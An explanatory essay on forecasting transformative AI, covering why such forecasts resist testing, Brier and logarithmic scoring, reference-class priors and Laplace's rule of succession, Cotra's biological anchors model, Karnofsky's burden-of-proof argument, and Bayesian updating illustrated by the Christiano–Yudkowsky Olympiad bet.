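# Calibrating and revising beliefs about transformative AI when forecasts are hard to test

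## What makes questions about transformative AI hard to test

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Nobody knows whether or when such systems will arrive, or what they will do. Governments, companies and charitable foundations still have to decide how much to spend on preparing, and how soon, so researchers estimate the probabilities of different outcomes by surveying experts, extrapolating trends and running forecasting contests.

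Forecasters usually improve through correction. A meteorologist who gives a 70% chance of rain finds out the next day whether it rained, and after a few hundred such forecasts can check whether rain followed about 70% of them. Someone who gives a 30% chance of transformative AI by 2045 may have to wait until 2045 to find out whether it arrived, and that single outcome will be weak evidence on whether 30% was sensible.

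### Terms and typical questions

*Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky, 2016), an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defines transformative AI by its effects, roughly as AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Under a more detailed version of the definition, AI would qualify if, for instance, it could do all the work of the scientists behind such a transition without human help, or do the jobs that made up most full-time employment in 2016 at about the cost of hiring people.

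Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work, though definitions vary between studies. Transformative AI is defined by its effects on the world rather than by what it can do. A system with large gaps in its abilities could still transform the world by speeding up one important science, and an AGI that cost too much to run might change little for years.

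A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. It therefore gives a credence, or degree of belief stated as a probability, that AI will reach the milestone by any given date. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord gives a median of 2038 for AI that could take over from humanity if its goals went wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away, and his credence that transformative AI will come within five years is about 1 in 5.

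Forecasters ask about dates, about effects and about disasters. Typical questions are:

- Date: in what year will AI systems be able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs?
- Impact: will the world economy grow by 10% or more in any one year before 2040?
- Catastrophe: will an AI system cause the deaths of more than 5% of the human population before 2100?

### Why outcomes correct so few of these forecasts

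AI will become transformative at most once, and any credence between 0 and 1 is compatible with either outcome of a single event. A forecaster who said 30% and one who said 60% can therefore both defend their forecasts whatever happens. Forecasts of nuclear war have the same problem. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997. They remarked that nobody will ever know whether the true annual risk of nuclear war between 1997 and 2022 was 5% or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the chance of 25 years without a nuclear war is about 28%.

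Another obstacle is that long-range forecasts provide little feedback. Someone forecasting a month ahead can predict, check and adjust a dozen times a year, while 25-year questions allow perhaps two rounds in a career. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, Sempere lists this lack of quick feedback first among the reasons to expect long-range forecasts to be worse. The 1997 panel also gave probabilities for nuclear war within a century, and the last of those forecasts will resolve in 2097. Researchers have tried substitutes for waiting, such as grading forecasters on how well they predict one another's answers, but these cannot show that the group as a whole is right.

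Vague wording can make a question hard to settle even after forecasters have waited for the outcome. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of an "AGI era", and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported that the ARC Prize Foundation, on whose reasoning test Astra had scored highly, did not claim that the model was AGI. It also reported that the computer scientist Toby Walsh expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition or a test.

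Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in 2023 that it had arrived, because language models could already do things nobody had directly trained them to do (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*). *A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper, measures models against a well-educated adult in ten areas of cognition, and GPT-5 scored only 57% on its scale. If a forecasting site had asked in 2020, without defining AGI, whether it would exist by the end of 2026, a forecaster who answered 5% and one who answered 95% could now both claim success.

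Question writers can fix a threshold, but it may miss the change they care about. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that some definitions of AGI rest on economic effects, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in world output. An accountant can check the profit figure, but a company might reach it with a popular product that leaves most of the economy as it was. Transformative AI is also hard to delimit, and Karnofsky conceded that even the detailed definition was far from precise. These concepts are still useful. Ord compares them to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can sensibly say that they will pass through it and rope themselves together beforehand, although no single step takes them from outside to inside. The concepts help people plan ahead, but they are hard to apply near the boundary, where someone has to score the forecast.

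If AI kills everyone, nobody will be left to credit the forecasters who warned of it. As long as people survive, the forecasters who put the risk of extinction nearest to zero will have the best scores, whether the true risk is one in a million or one in three. Lesser disasters leave survivors who can score the forecasts, so the problem is total only for extinction. Very good outcomes also distort incentives. Sempere observes that a forecaster who wants to win a prize should lean towards "no" on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth, because a prize is worth little to people who are already that rich.

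Finally, a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If a high estimate of danger persuades a government to act and the danger passes, the estimate looks alarmist in hindsight. Forecasters could instead estimate the risk if nobody takes precautions, but that estimate can't be tested once somebody does. Warnings can also help bring about what they warn against. Eliezer Yudkowsky spent years warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, and in February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that he thought Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting people interested in it.

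### Scoring a forecast

When a question has a known outcome, forecasters call it resolved and can score the answers. The Brier score is the squared distance between the probability and the outcome. The logarithmic score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. If f is the forecast, and x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not:

Brier score = (f − x)²

Logarithmic score = −ln(f) if the event happens, −ln(1 − f) if it does not

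Lower is better on both. In an invented example, Ada gives a 20% chance that an AI system will run a mid-sized company's accounts for a year without human help before 2030, and Ben gives 2%.

| Forecast | Brier, event happens | Brier, no event | Log, event happens | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada, 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 | 1.61 | 0.22 |
| Ben, 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 | 3.91 | 0.02 |

If the event happens, Ben's Brier score is one and a half times Ada's, while his logarithmic score is nearly two and a half times hers. The two scoring rules differ more as forecasts approach zero. The Brier score cannot exceed 1, but a forecaster who gives 0% to an event that happens gets an infinite logarithmic score. For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for extreme risks, although they had to change every 0% in their own data to 1% to use it.

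Both are proper scoring rules, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they actually believe. If Ada believes 20% and reports 20%, her expected Brier score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Reporting 10% would raise it to 0.17, and reporting 0% would raise it to 0.20. A rule that used the absolute difference between forecast and outcome would not be proper, because Ada would do best by reporting 0%.

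An average score mixes two abilities. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Resolution, in the sense used for scoring, is how well the forecasts separate events from non-events. Imagine 100 questions on which 20 events occur. A forecaster who says 20% every time has perfect calibration and no resolution, and scores 0.16. Another forecaster gives 36% to 50 of the questions, of which 18 come true, and 4% to the other 50, of which 2 come true. Calibration is again perfect, but the score falls to 0.134 because the forecaster could tell likelier events from less likely ones. In general:

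Average Brier score = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² + o(1 − o) − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, nₖ is how often the forecaster gave the probability fₖ, oₖ is the share of those events that happened, and o is the share of all events that happened. The first term measures miscalibration and the last measures resolution. The middle term depends only on the questions, so two equally skilled people may get different scores if they answered different questions. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, specialists in nuclear proliferation scored 0.034 on which countries would declare nuclear weapons, and non-specialists scored 0.057. Their calibration terms were almost the same, at 0.002 and 0.003, but the specialists' resolution was 0.046 and the non-specialists' was 0.023. Nearly all of the specialists' advantage therefore came from distinguishing the countries that would declare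 nuclear weapons from those that would not.

### Why rare events defeat the scores

Suppose two forecasters estimate the chances of the same twenty independent disasters. One gives each disaster a 1% chance and the other gives each 5%. The chance that none of the twenty happens is 0.99²⁰, or 82%, if the true rate is 1%, and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, if it is 5%.

So a blank record is the most likely result if the rate is 1%, but it is also quite common if the rate is 5%. It is only 2.3 times as probable in the first case. An observer who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would be only about 70% confident in the 1% rate after twenty resolved questions. The scores can also favor the worse forecaster. When nothing happens, the 1% forecaster wins under both rules, and if the true rate is 5%, this will happen 36% of the time. With 59 independent questions, a blank record would be less than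 5% likely at that rate, but the 1% forecaster would also win if exactly one event occurred, and so would still win about 20% of the time. Questions about AI disasters are rarely independent, because they involve the same few companies and techniques, so 59 of them may provide little more information than a handful of independent ones.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument with a thought experiment. Two forecasters answer separate sets of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. One forecaster is perfect, and the other errs only by never giving a probability below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. To be 95% sure that the perfect forecaster scores better, a judge would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule. They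 conclude that overestimating very small risks is "simply empirically undetectable".

That is too strong as a general claim. The numbers are so large partly because the set-up assumes that only one question in a hundred falls in the range where the forecasters differ, and that the two never answer the same questions. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and none occurs, there is good reason to think 1% is too high, because at that rate all 300 would fail to occur only about 5% of the time. But nobody has 300 independent events that resemble AI catastrophe, so the practical conclusion still holds.

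### Confidence, humility and evasion

Overconfidence means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or intervals too narrow, for the evidence a person holds. Underconfidence is the opposite error. A forecaster is overconfident if only 75% of the events they give a 95% chance come true, and underconfident if 85% of the events they give a 60% chance do. A forecast can be overconfident in either direction. If the evidence on some AI milestone supports a probability near 50%, a person who says 2% is as overconfident as one who says 98%, even though 2% sounds cautious.

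Epistemic humility means holding no more confidence than the evidence and one's own reliability warrant, while still stating a view. Ord's interval of 3 to 100 years is humble in this sense, but it still commits him to specific claims, such as a roughly one-in-ten chance that transformative AI arrives within three years. A forecaster who uses vague language makes no such commitment. In 1961 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the planned invasion of Cuba had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of 3 to 1 against, but Kennedy read them as much more encouraging. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) takes this example from Tetlock's work.

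Refusing to answer may be harmless, and can look modest, when a person has no decision to make. But a government has to choose what to do, and even doing nothing suits some timelines much better than others. Ord describes a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and who carries on as if it won't because the experts also find that outcome credible. The uncertainty was real, but it didn't justify assuming the convenient outcome.

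### What is known about accuracy at long range

Muehlhauser looked for evidence on forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found little of use. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 gave no standard of reliability. Others are precise enough, such as a 1980 forecast of 6.35 billion people in 2000, but forecasters seldom attached the probabilities needed to measure calibration. There was also usually no simple method, such as extending the previous trend, to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study of several hundred long-range forecasts, but it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 description of the space antennas that would stand in 1985 therefore counted as 13 years wrong, because the antennas were already there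 in 1972.

Tetlock's research is the main exception. Figures that Muehlhauser extracts from Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) show that experts' accuracy was low even for short-range forecasts and declined only slightly for longer ones. Between forecasts of one or two years and forecasts of mostly three to five, experts' average calibration error rose from 0.023 to 0.026, and the share of the variation in outcomes that they predicted fell from about 16% to about 13%. The book is nonetheless the usual source for the claim that expert accuracy falls towards chance about five years out.

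The 25-year forecasts could not be scored until 2022. In Tetlock and colleagues' results, proliferation specialists had a Brier score of 0.05 at that range, non-specialists 0.08, and a formula that gave every country the average rate of change 0.10, even though the formula had the advantage of using a rate known only in hindsight. Specialists gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that later declared nuclear weapons and 9% to those that did not. On changes to national borders, specialists and non-specialists both scored 0.15, only a little better than the formula's 0.17.

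This study is real but limited evidence of foresight over a quarter of a century. It had 13 forecasters in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who spent about a minute on each country. All the positive cases of proliferation came from three countries, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers had also picked variables that change slowly, to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Specialists gave nuclear war within ten years an average chance of 5%, against 13% among non-specialists, so they scored better when no war came. A single nuclear war would have reversed that finding. Transformative AI does not closely resemble a slow-moving variable with known precedents, so success in forecasting proliferation is weak evidence at best that people can forecast transformative AI.

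Most of what researchers know about skilled forecasters comes from questions with much shorter time horizons. Tetlock's later Good Judgment Project identified superforecasters, people with a proven record of accuracy on short-term questions, mostly about geopolitics and economics. Most of the project's forecasts looked one to six months ahead. About a year before a question closed, ordinary participants did no better than chance at picking the likelier side, while superforecasters did substantially better and were roughly as accurate as they were four months before closing. Muehlhauser reads this as compatible with a slow decline in accuracy over longer periods, but it is also compatible with other patterns, because one year of data can't show how accurate forecasts would be twenty years out.

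Forecasters may even learn the wrong lessons from short-term questions. Sempere suggests that "things will change more slowly than you think" is a good rule for the next few months and possibly a bad one for the next few decades. If a great upheaval has a 2% chance of happening each year, a forecaster who always predicts no change has about a two-in-three chance of still having a perfect record after twenty years. That record would be better than the record of someone who correctly gave 2% throughout. Good short-term forecasters also disagree about AI. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that includes Sempere, expected more transformative change from AI than did the superforecasters whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for its tournament on existential risk. Both groups had earned their reputations on questions that resolved quickly, so their reputations don't help us choose between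 their forecasts about transformative AI.

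## Choosing a starting probability

Estimating the chance of transformative AI by some date requires a prior, which is the probability a person assigns before taking a given piece of evidence into account. Two people who agree about all the later evidence will still reach different conclusions if their priors are far apart, so part of the argument about AI timelines is about which prior to start from.

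### Reference classes and the outside view

The usual way to choose a prior is to treat the case at hand as one of many. To estimate how long a new building will stand, for example, a forecaster can look up how long similar buildings have lasted. Those buildings are the reference class, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this approach the outside view. The inside view starts from the particulars of the case, which for AI include what current systems can do and which obstacles researchers have yet to overcome.

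Every case belongs to many reference classes, though, and they can give very different starting probabilities. AGI would be a new technology, a long-standing research goal and perhaps the start of a revolution in economic growth. Tom Davidson's *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, estimated for each of four classes the chance that a first year of AI research would have produced AGI. Davidson counted a program as AGI only if it cost no more than a human doing the same work.

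| Reference class | Chance in the first year | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1 in 3,000; cautious estimate 1 in 300; optimistic estimate 1 in 50 | Eleven past successes, with a median of 75 years to completion |
| All the transformative technologies that fields were pursuing in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | About ten under way, with fewer than 0.5 expected to arrive in a decade |
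| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Two assumed in all of history |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | The rate at which mathematicians had solved open conjectures |

The conjectures have the best data but the least in common with AGI. Developments that transformed society look more like what people mean by transformative AI, but Davidson accepted that there might be none with a comparable impact. He thought the ambitious technologies were the most informative class, even though a list of successes leaves out the projects that failed. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a central figure of 1 in 300. He thought a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction.

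### The rule of succession

Turning a first-year chance into a forecast for a later date requires accounting for the years that have passed without AGI, which numbered 64 by 2020. Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a rule for learning from repeated failures. If every trial has the same unknown chance of success, and all values of that chance seem equally likely at the outset, then after n failures in a row from the start, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). With one trial a year since 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College founded the field, the rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

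Davidson rejected this answer because Laplace's rule, applied from the start of AI research in 1956, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and a 91% chance within the first ten. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length. If a trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of AGI within the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

The remedy is to let the forecaster choose the first-year chance. Let p be the unknown chance of success in any one year. The forecaster spreads belief over the possible values of p with a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

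p^(α−1) (1 − p)^(β−1)

and whose average is α/(α + β). The two parameters work like imaginary past results, α successes and β failures, and Laplace's rule sets both to 1. For any given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the density by this gives another beta distribution, with β + n in place of β. The chance of success in the next year is therefore

α / (α + β + n) = 1 / (γ + n/α)

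where γ = (α + β)/α, so that 1/γ is the first-year chance. Davidson preferred α = 1. The chance that the next year fails is then (γ + n − 1)/(γ + n). Multiplying such terms for m years in a row cancels everything except the first numerator and the last denominator, which leaves

Chance of success within m years = m / (γ + n + m − 1)

With a first-year chance of 1 in 300 and 64 failures by the end of 2020, the chance of success in the 16 years to the end of 2036 is 16/(300 + 64 + 16 − 1) = 16/379, or about 4.2%. A first-year chance of 1 in 50 gives 12%, and 1 in 1,000 gives 1.5%.

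Under this formula, decades of failure barely change a starting probability that was already low. They lower the annual chance from 1/300 to 1/364, or from 1/1,000 to 1/1,064. In this framework, a forecast well below 5% therefore has to come mainly from believing at the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, not from the long record of failure, which people sometimes argue shows that AGI must be far off. Failure has more effect on optimists, and anyone who gave the first year a one-in-ten chance in 1956 should have come down to 1/74 by 2020.

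The parameter α sets how quickly repeated failure lowers the estimate. If the annual chance starts at 1/100, fifty years without success lower it to 1/600 when α is 0.1, 1/150 when α is 1, and 1/105 when α is 10. Davidson judged the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small. The choice of α affects the forecast less than the first-year chance does. Within his preferred range for α, 0.5 to 1, the central estimate for 2036 varies only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

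### Changing the starting year and the unit of effort

The year 1956 is a natural place to start counting, but others have a case. Computing power comparable to that of a brain first became affordable around 2000, and philosophers began trying to represent thought as a system of symbols around 1650. Davidson gives these chances of AGI by 2036:

| First-year chance | Counting from 2000 | From 1956 | From 1650 | From 5000 BC |
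|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 19% | 12% | 3.7% | 0.23% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 8.9% | 3.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 300 | 4.8% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 0.22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 0.20% |

The last column assumes that a year in the Bronze Age offered the same chance of inventing AGI as 2019 did. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years, and the estimate based on a first-year chance of 1 in 300 rose back to about 3%.

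The unit of effort makes more difference. If progress depends on research done rather than time elapsed, a trial can be a 1% increase in the total research years spent on AI. Davidson set the first-trial chance so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014, would get the same forecast as before. At that rate, 299 years contain about 1,265 such increases. But AI research had been growing at about 11% a year, which gives roughly 671 increases in the 64 years to 2020 and another 168 in the next 16. The chance by 2036 becomes 168/(1,265 + 671 + 168), or 8%.

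A trial can also be a 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system. That computing power was growing even faster, so more trials fall before 2036. The result depends on future spending, and Davidson tried both $100 million and $100 billion for the largest training run by 2036.

| Unit of trial | Low | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
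| Research years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

To combine these versions, Davidson gave each a starting weight and then reduced the weight of those that had made AGI by 2020 likely. Suppose a forecaster puts equal weight on first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The probability of 64 years without AGI is 12% under the first, 61% under the second and 94% under the third, so their weights in 2020 become 7%, 36% and 56%. This reweighting lowers the combined chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. With all three units included, and a 10% starting weight on AGI being impossible, the report's central estimate was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. Its range for 2036 was 1% to 18%.

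One commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post explaining the report, argued that a "first trial" of AGI research is not a clear-cut event and has no sensible probability. The objection has some merit, since nobody could have built AGI in 1957. Davidson responded by testing models in which researchers must complete several tasks before AGI arrives. Early success is very unlikely in these models, but if the chance of success within the first century is held fixed, the estimate for 2036 rises from 4.2% to between 5.4% and 6.9%.

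A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same prior should also work for mind reading or greatly extended lifespans. Davidson set the limit of 1 in 100 partly to avoid predicting too many such inventions. A better check would be to list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter, apply the method to them and see whether its probabilities were well calibrated. The report leaves that test to future research, so its numbers are based on judgment about the reference classes, not on a record of success.

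### Biological anchors

In his calculation, Davidson deliberately ignores what building AGI would take. Ajeya Cotra, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, tries to estimate this with a model in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), using the brain and evolution as guides, though she forecasts transformative AI rather than AGI. In a 2021 AXRP podcast interview, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, she defined transformative AI as software that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25.

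The model needs four estimates:

1. How many arithmetic operations it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020.
2. How quickly better algorithms reduce that number.
3. How quickly the price of computation falls.
4. How much a developer would spend on one training run.

The last three determine how large a training run developers can afford each year, after adjusting for better algorithms. The chance that transformative AI can be built by a given year is then roughly the chance that this size exceeds the requirement.

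Cotra used several biological "anchors" to estimate the requirement itself. One is the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. At about 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years, this comes to roughly 10²⁴ operations, a few times what OpenAI used in 2020 to train its language model GPT-3. Another is the computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals over the course of evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. Estimates for an artificial network about as powerful as a brain fall between these two. They depend on how long the network has to work on a task to get one piece of training data, which might be seconds or years. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, Cotra spread 90% of her probability over the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.

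*Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*, a critique of forecasts that relied on the model, collects the results:

| | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI by 2036 | 2% | 18% | 45% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| Median year | 2090 | 2050 | 2040 |

The model was detailed, but it gave a wider range for 2036 than Davidson's did. Adding inputs does not make a prior more precise if the forecaster has to guess most of them.

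In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled that in 2020 she had given transformative AI about a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She now gave it 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Her most important reason was that she had lowered the threshold. She had pictured AI that could automate nearly all remote work, including science, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because faster AI research would soon supply the rest. Two other reasons were that she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, and that deep learning could have stalled since then but had not.

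Cotra acknowledged pressures on her judgment in both directions. She might revise too little because a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable. She might also revise too much, because most of her friends expected transformative AI soon and she had spent far more time picturing fast progress than slow.

Critics attacked both the anchors and the way Cotra combined them. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that the brain's computation was a poor guide to what engineers would need, and expected new methods to make the calculation irrelevant. David Roodman, who reviewed the draft, questioned how it merged its anchors (*Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*). Averaging the distributions around 10²⁴ and 10⁴¹ treats them as rival theories and leaves a peak at each. Treating them instead as two equally noisy measurements of one quantity would produce a single peak near 10³²·⁵, which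 neither anchor favored.

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the bio anchors model's apparent complexity hid its dependence on one or two uncertain trends. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such trends instead of distributions.

Later events have supported these last two criticisms. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the report's assumptions with later data. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but she assumed that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year, when their efficiency actually tripled each year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months. She then assumed slower progress than the study found,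 and said she had studied this input least. Because algorithms improved faster and training runs lasted longer than she assumed, effective computation grew by a factor of 10.7 a year instead of the projected 3.6. Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the projected rate and about 12 at the actual rate.

The 2050 median is therefore out of date. By early 2026, as Alexander notes, most forecasts ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s. The anchors distorted the estimate less than critics had expected, because the extreme ones largely cancelled out. Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late, but the change of method he anticipated had not taken place. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky had accepted most of the criticisms of the model but defended it as a way to set rough bounds. Even those bounds were too narrow at the early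 end, since the model gave transformative AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the median date that forecasters gave in 2026.

### The burden of proof

Many people find the claim that AI will remake the world within decades so wild that they would want overwhelming evidence before taking any such calculation seriously. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, tries to turn this reaction into an argument about priors. People doubt a founder who says a start-up will be the next Google, because almost no start-ups become that successful. Applying the same reasoning to AI requires choosing a reference class for it.

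Karnofsky argued for a chance of more than 10% that transformative AI would arrive by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also gave at least even odds that humans would soon afterwards cease to be the main force in world events, and at least even odds that, if this happened, whatever replaced them could found a stable civilization across the galaxy. Multiplying two-thirds by one-half twice gives about 17%, and Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century, in one sense or another, at 15–30%.

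A skeptic can answer that the prior should be low because only one century can be the most important. If humanity's future is as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the prior falls below one in ten million. Karnofsky replies that some centuries are likelier candidates than others. People who live near the start of a very long history are unusually well placed to affect the rest, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier ones combined. If a galaxy-wide civilization is likely to begin within the next 100,000 years, an average century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one in which it begins. Raising that probability to 15% would still take evidence about 180 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false.

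For the arrival of AGI alone, the gap is much smaller. Davidson's central estimate was 13% by 2060. Raising it to 50% requires evidence only about seven times as probable if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. This is why Karnofsky thinks the burden of proof is not enormous.

Economic growth gives skeptics a better reference class than a count of centuries. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for more than 200 years, and transformative AI might mean growth of 100% a year or more. Karnofsky called this a reasonable perspective and said it made him particularly skeptical of dates before 2036. But a forecaster who looks back 10,000 years will find that growth has mostly accelerated, and one model that extends this acceleration predicts explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. That projection came with a warning to take it loosely, because the model could not fully account for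 a change as sudden as the industrial revolution.

Skeptics are right that extraordinary claims need stronger evidence. This follows from probability theory, and Karnofsky doesn't dispute it. He objects to rules so general that people following them would dismiss the most important century even if they were living in it, such as refusing to believe anyone who says their own cause has enormous stakes. That is a fair objection to an absolute rule, but, as he accepts, most people who make such claims are wrong, so the claims still deserve a low starting probability.

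Karnofsky's case is strongest against priors like one in ten million, which depend on ignoring everything known about the present century. It is weaker for the later steps in his argument. The history of research projects can inform a guess about when AGI will arrive, but not about whether AGI would displace humanity or settle the galaxy. Someone can accept Davidson's 13% and still ask for much more evidence about what would follow. The reports Karnofsky cites are also less independent than they look, since Open Philanthropy produced most of them and, as he discloses, he was its co-chief executive.

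### What a prior adds to direct evidence

A prior like Davidson's stops being useful when better information is available. There is no reason to use the rule of succession to predict when the next iPhone will be released if Apple has already announced the date. The same is true for quantities that have followed a steady trend, such as the number of transistors on a chip, because a forecaster can measure how far away a goal is and how fast the quantity is approaching it.

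AI has moved towards that situation since 2021. If six more years without AGI count as failures, Davidson's calendar-year formula gives a 10/379 chance, or 2.6%, for the ten years from 2027 to 2036. The estimate has fallen from 4.2% even though AI improved enormously over the period, because the formula doesn't count partial success. Forecasters who look at capabilities have often raised their estimates instead. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its author had expected AI to progress a little more slowly in 2026 than in 2025, but came to expect faster progress. This was partly because AI systems could often complete very large programming tasks when their work was easy to check.

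Strong evidence also makes the choice of prior less important. Suppose one person starts with a 4% probability that AGI is near and another starts with 15%. If both see evidence that is 100 times as probable under that hypothesis as under the alternative, they end at 81% and 95%. If the evidence is only three times as probable, they end at 11% and 35%, and the prior still accounts for most of their disagreement.

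Priors have the most lasting influence on the later part of a timeline, because evidence about current systems bears mostly on whether current methods will soon be enough for transformative AI. If those methods stall, a forecaster will know much less about what comes next, and the slow-moving estimates from reference classes become relevant again. In her 2022 forecast, Cotra expected to fall back on simple priors if most of the models behind her short timelines proved wrong, so her probability rose only very slowly towards 75% in the decades after 2050.

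## How far new evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule determines how far each new piece of evidence should move a forecaster's prior. People can also use the rule's consequences to check their changes of mind without waiting for an outcome.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. For a claim H and evidence E, Bayes' rule is:

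P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

New odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

To turn odds back into a credence, divide them by one plus themselves.

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave a gold medal an 8% chance and recorded Yudkowsky's figure as at least 16%. He also wrote in advance that a win would raise his credence in transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

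Only one pair of likelihoods fits these three numbers. Christiano must have thought a medal 12.8% likely if transformative AI was coming by 2040, and 6.4% likely if it wasn't. The calculation runs:

- Old odds: 25/75 = 1/3
- Likelihood ratio: 12.8/6.4 = 2
- New odds: 1/3 × 2 = 2/3
- New credence: (2/3) / (1 + 2/3) = 40%

If no AI had won, the likelihood ratio would have been 87.2/93.6, or 0.93, and his credence would have fallen to 23.7%. He already expected no medal, so that result would have lowered his credence by little more than one point, whereas a medal raised it by 15.

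In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores, and Christiano agreed that the prediction market on the question should resolve to yes. Bayes' rule also applies to how much to trust the two forecasters. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, so the result doubled the odds in favor of trusting Yudkowsky. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI had won, the odds would have shifted toward Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. He also said that neither of them had thought hard about the question, so observers could reasonably ignore the result. One commenter suggested a factor of about 1.05 instead of 2. The lower figure is easier to defend, because a quick guess about a mathematics contest depends only partly on a person's general view of AI.

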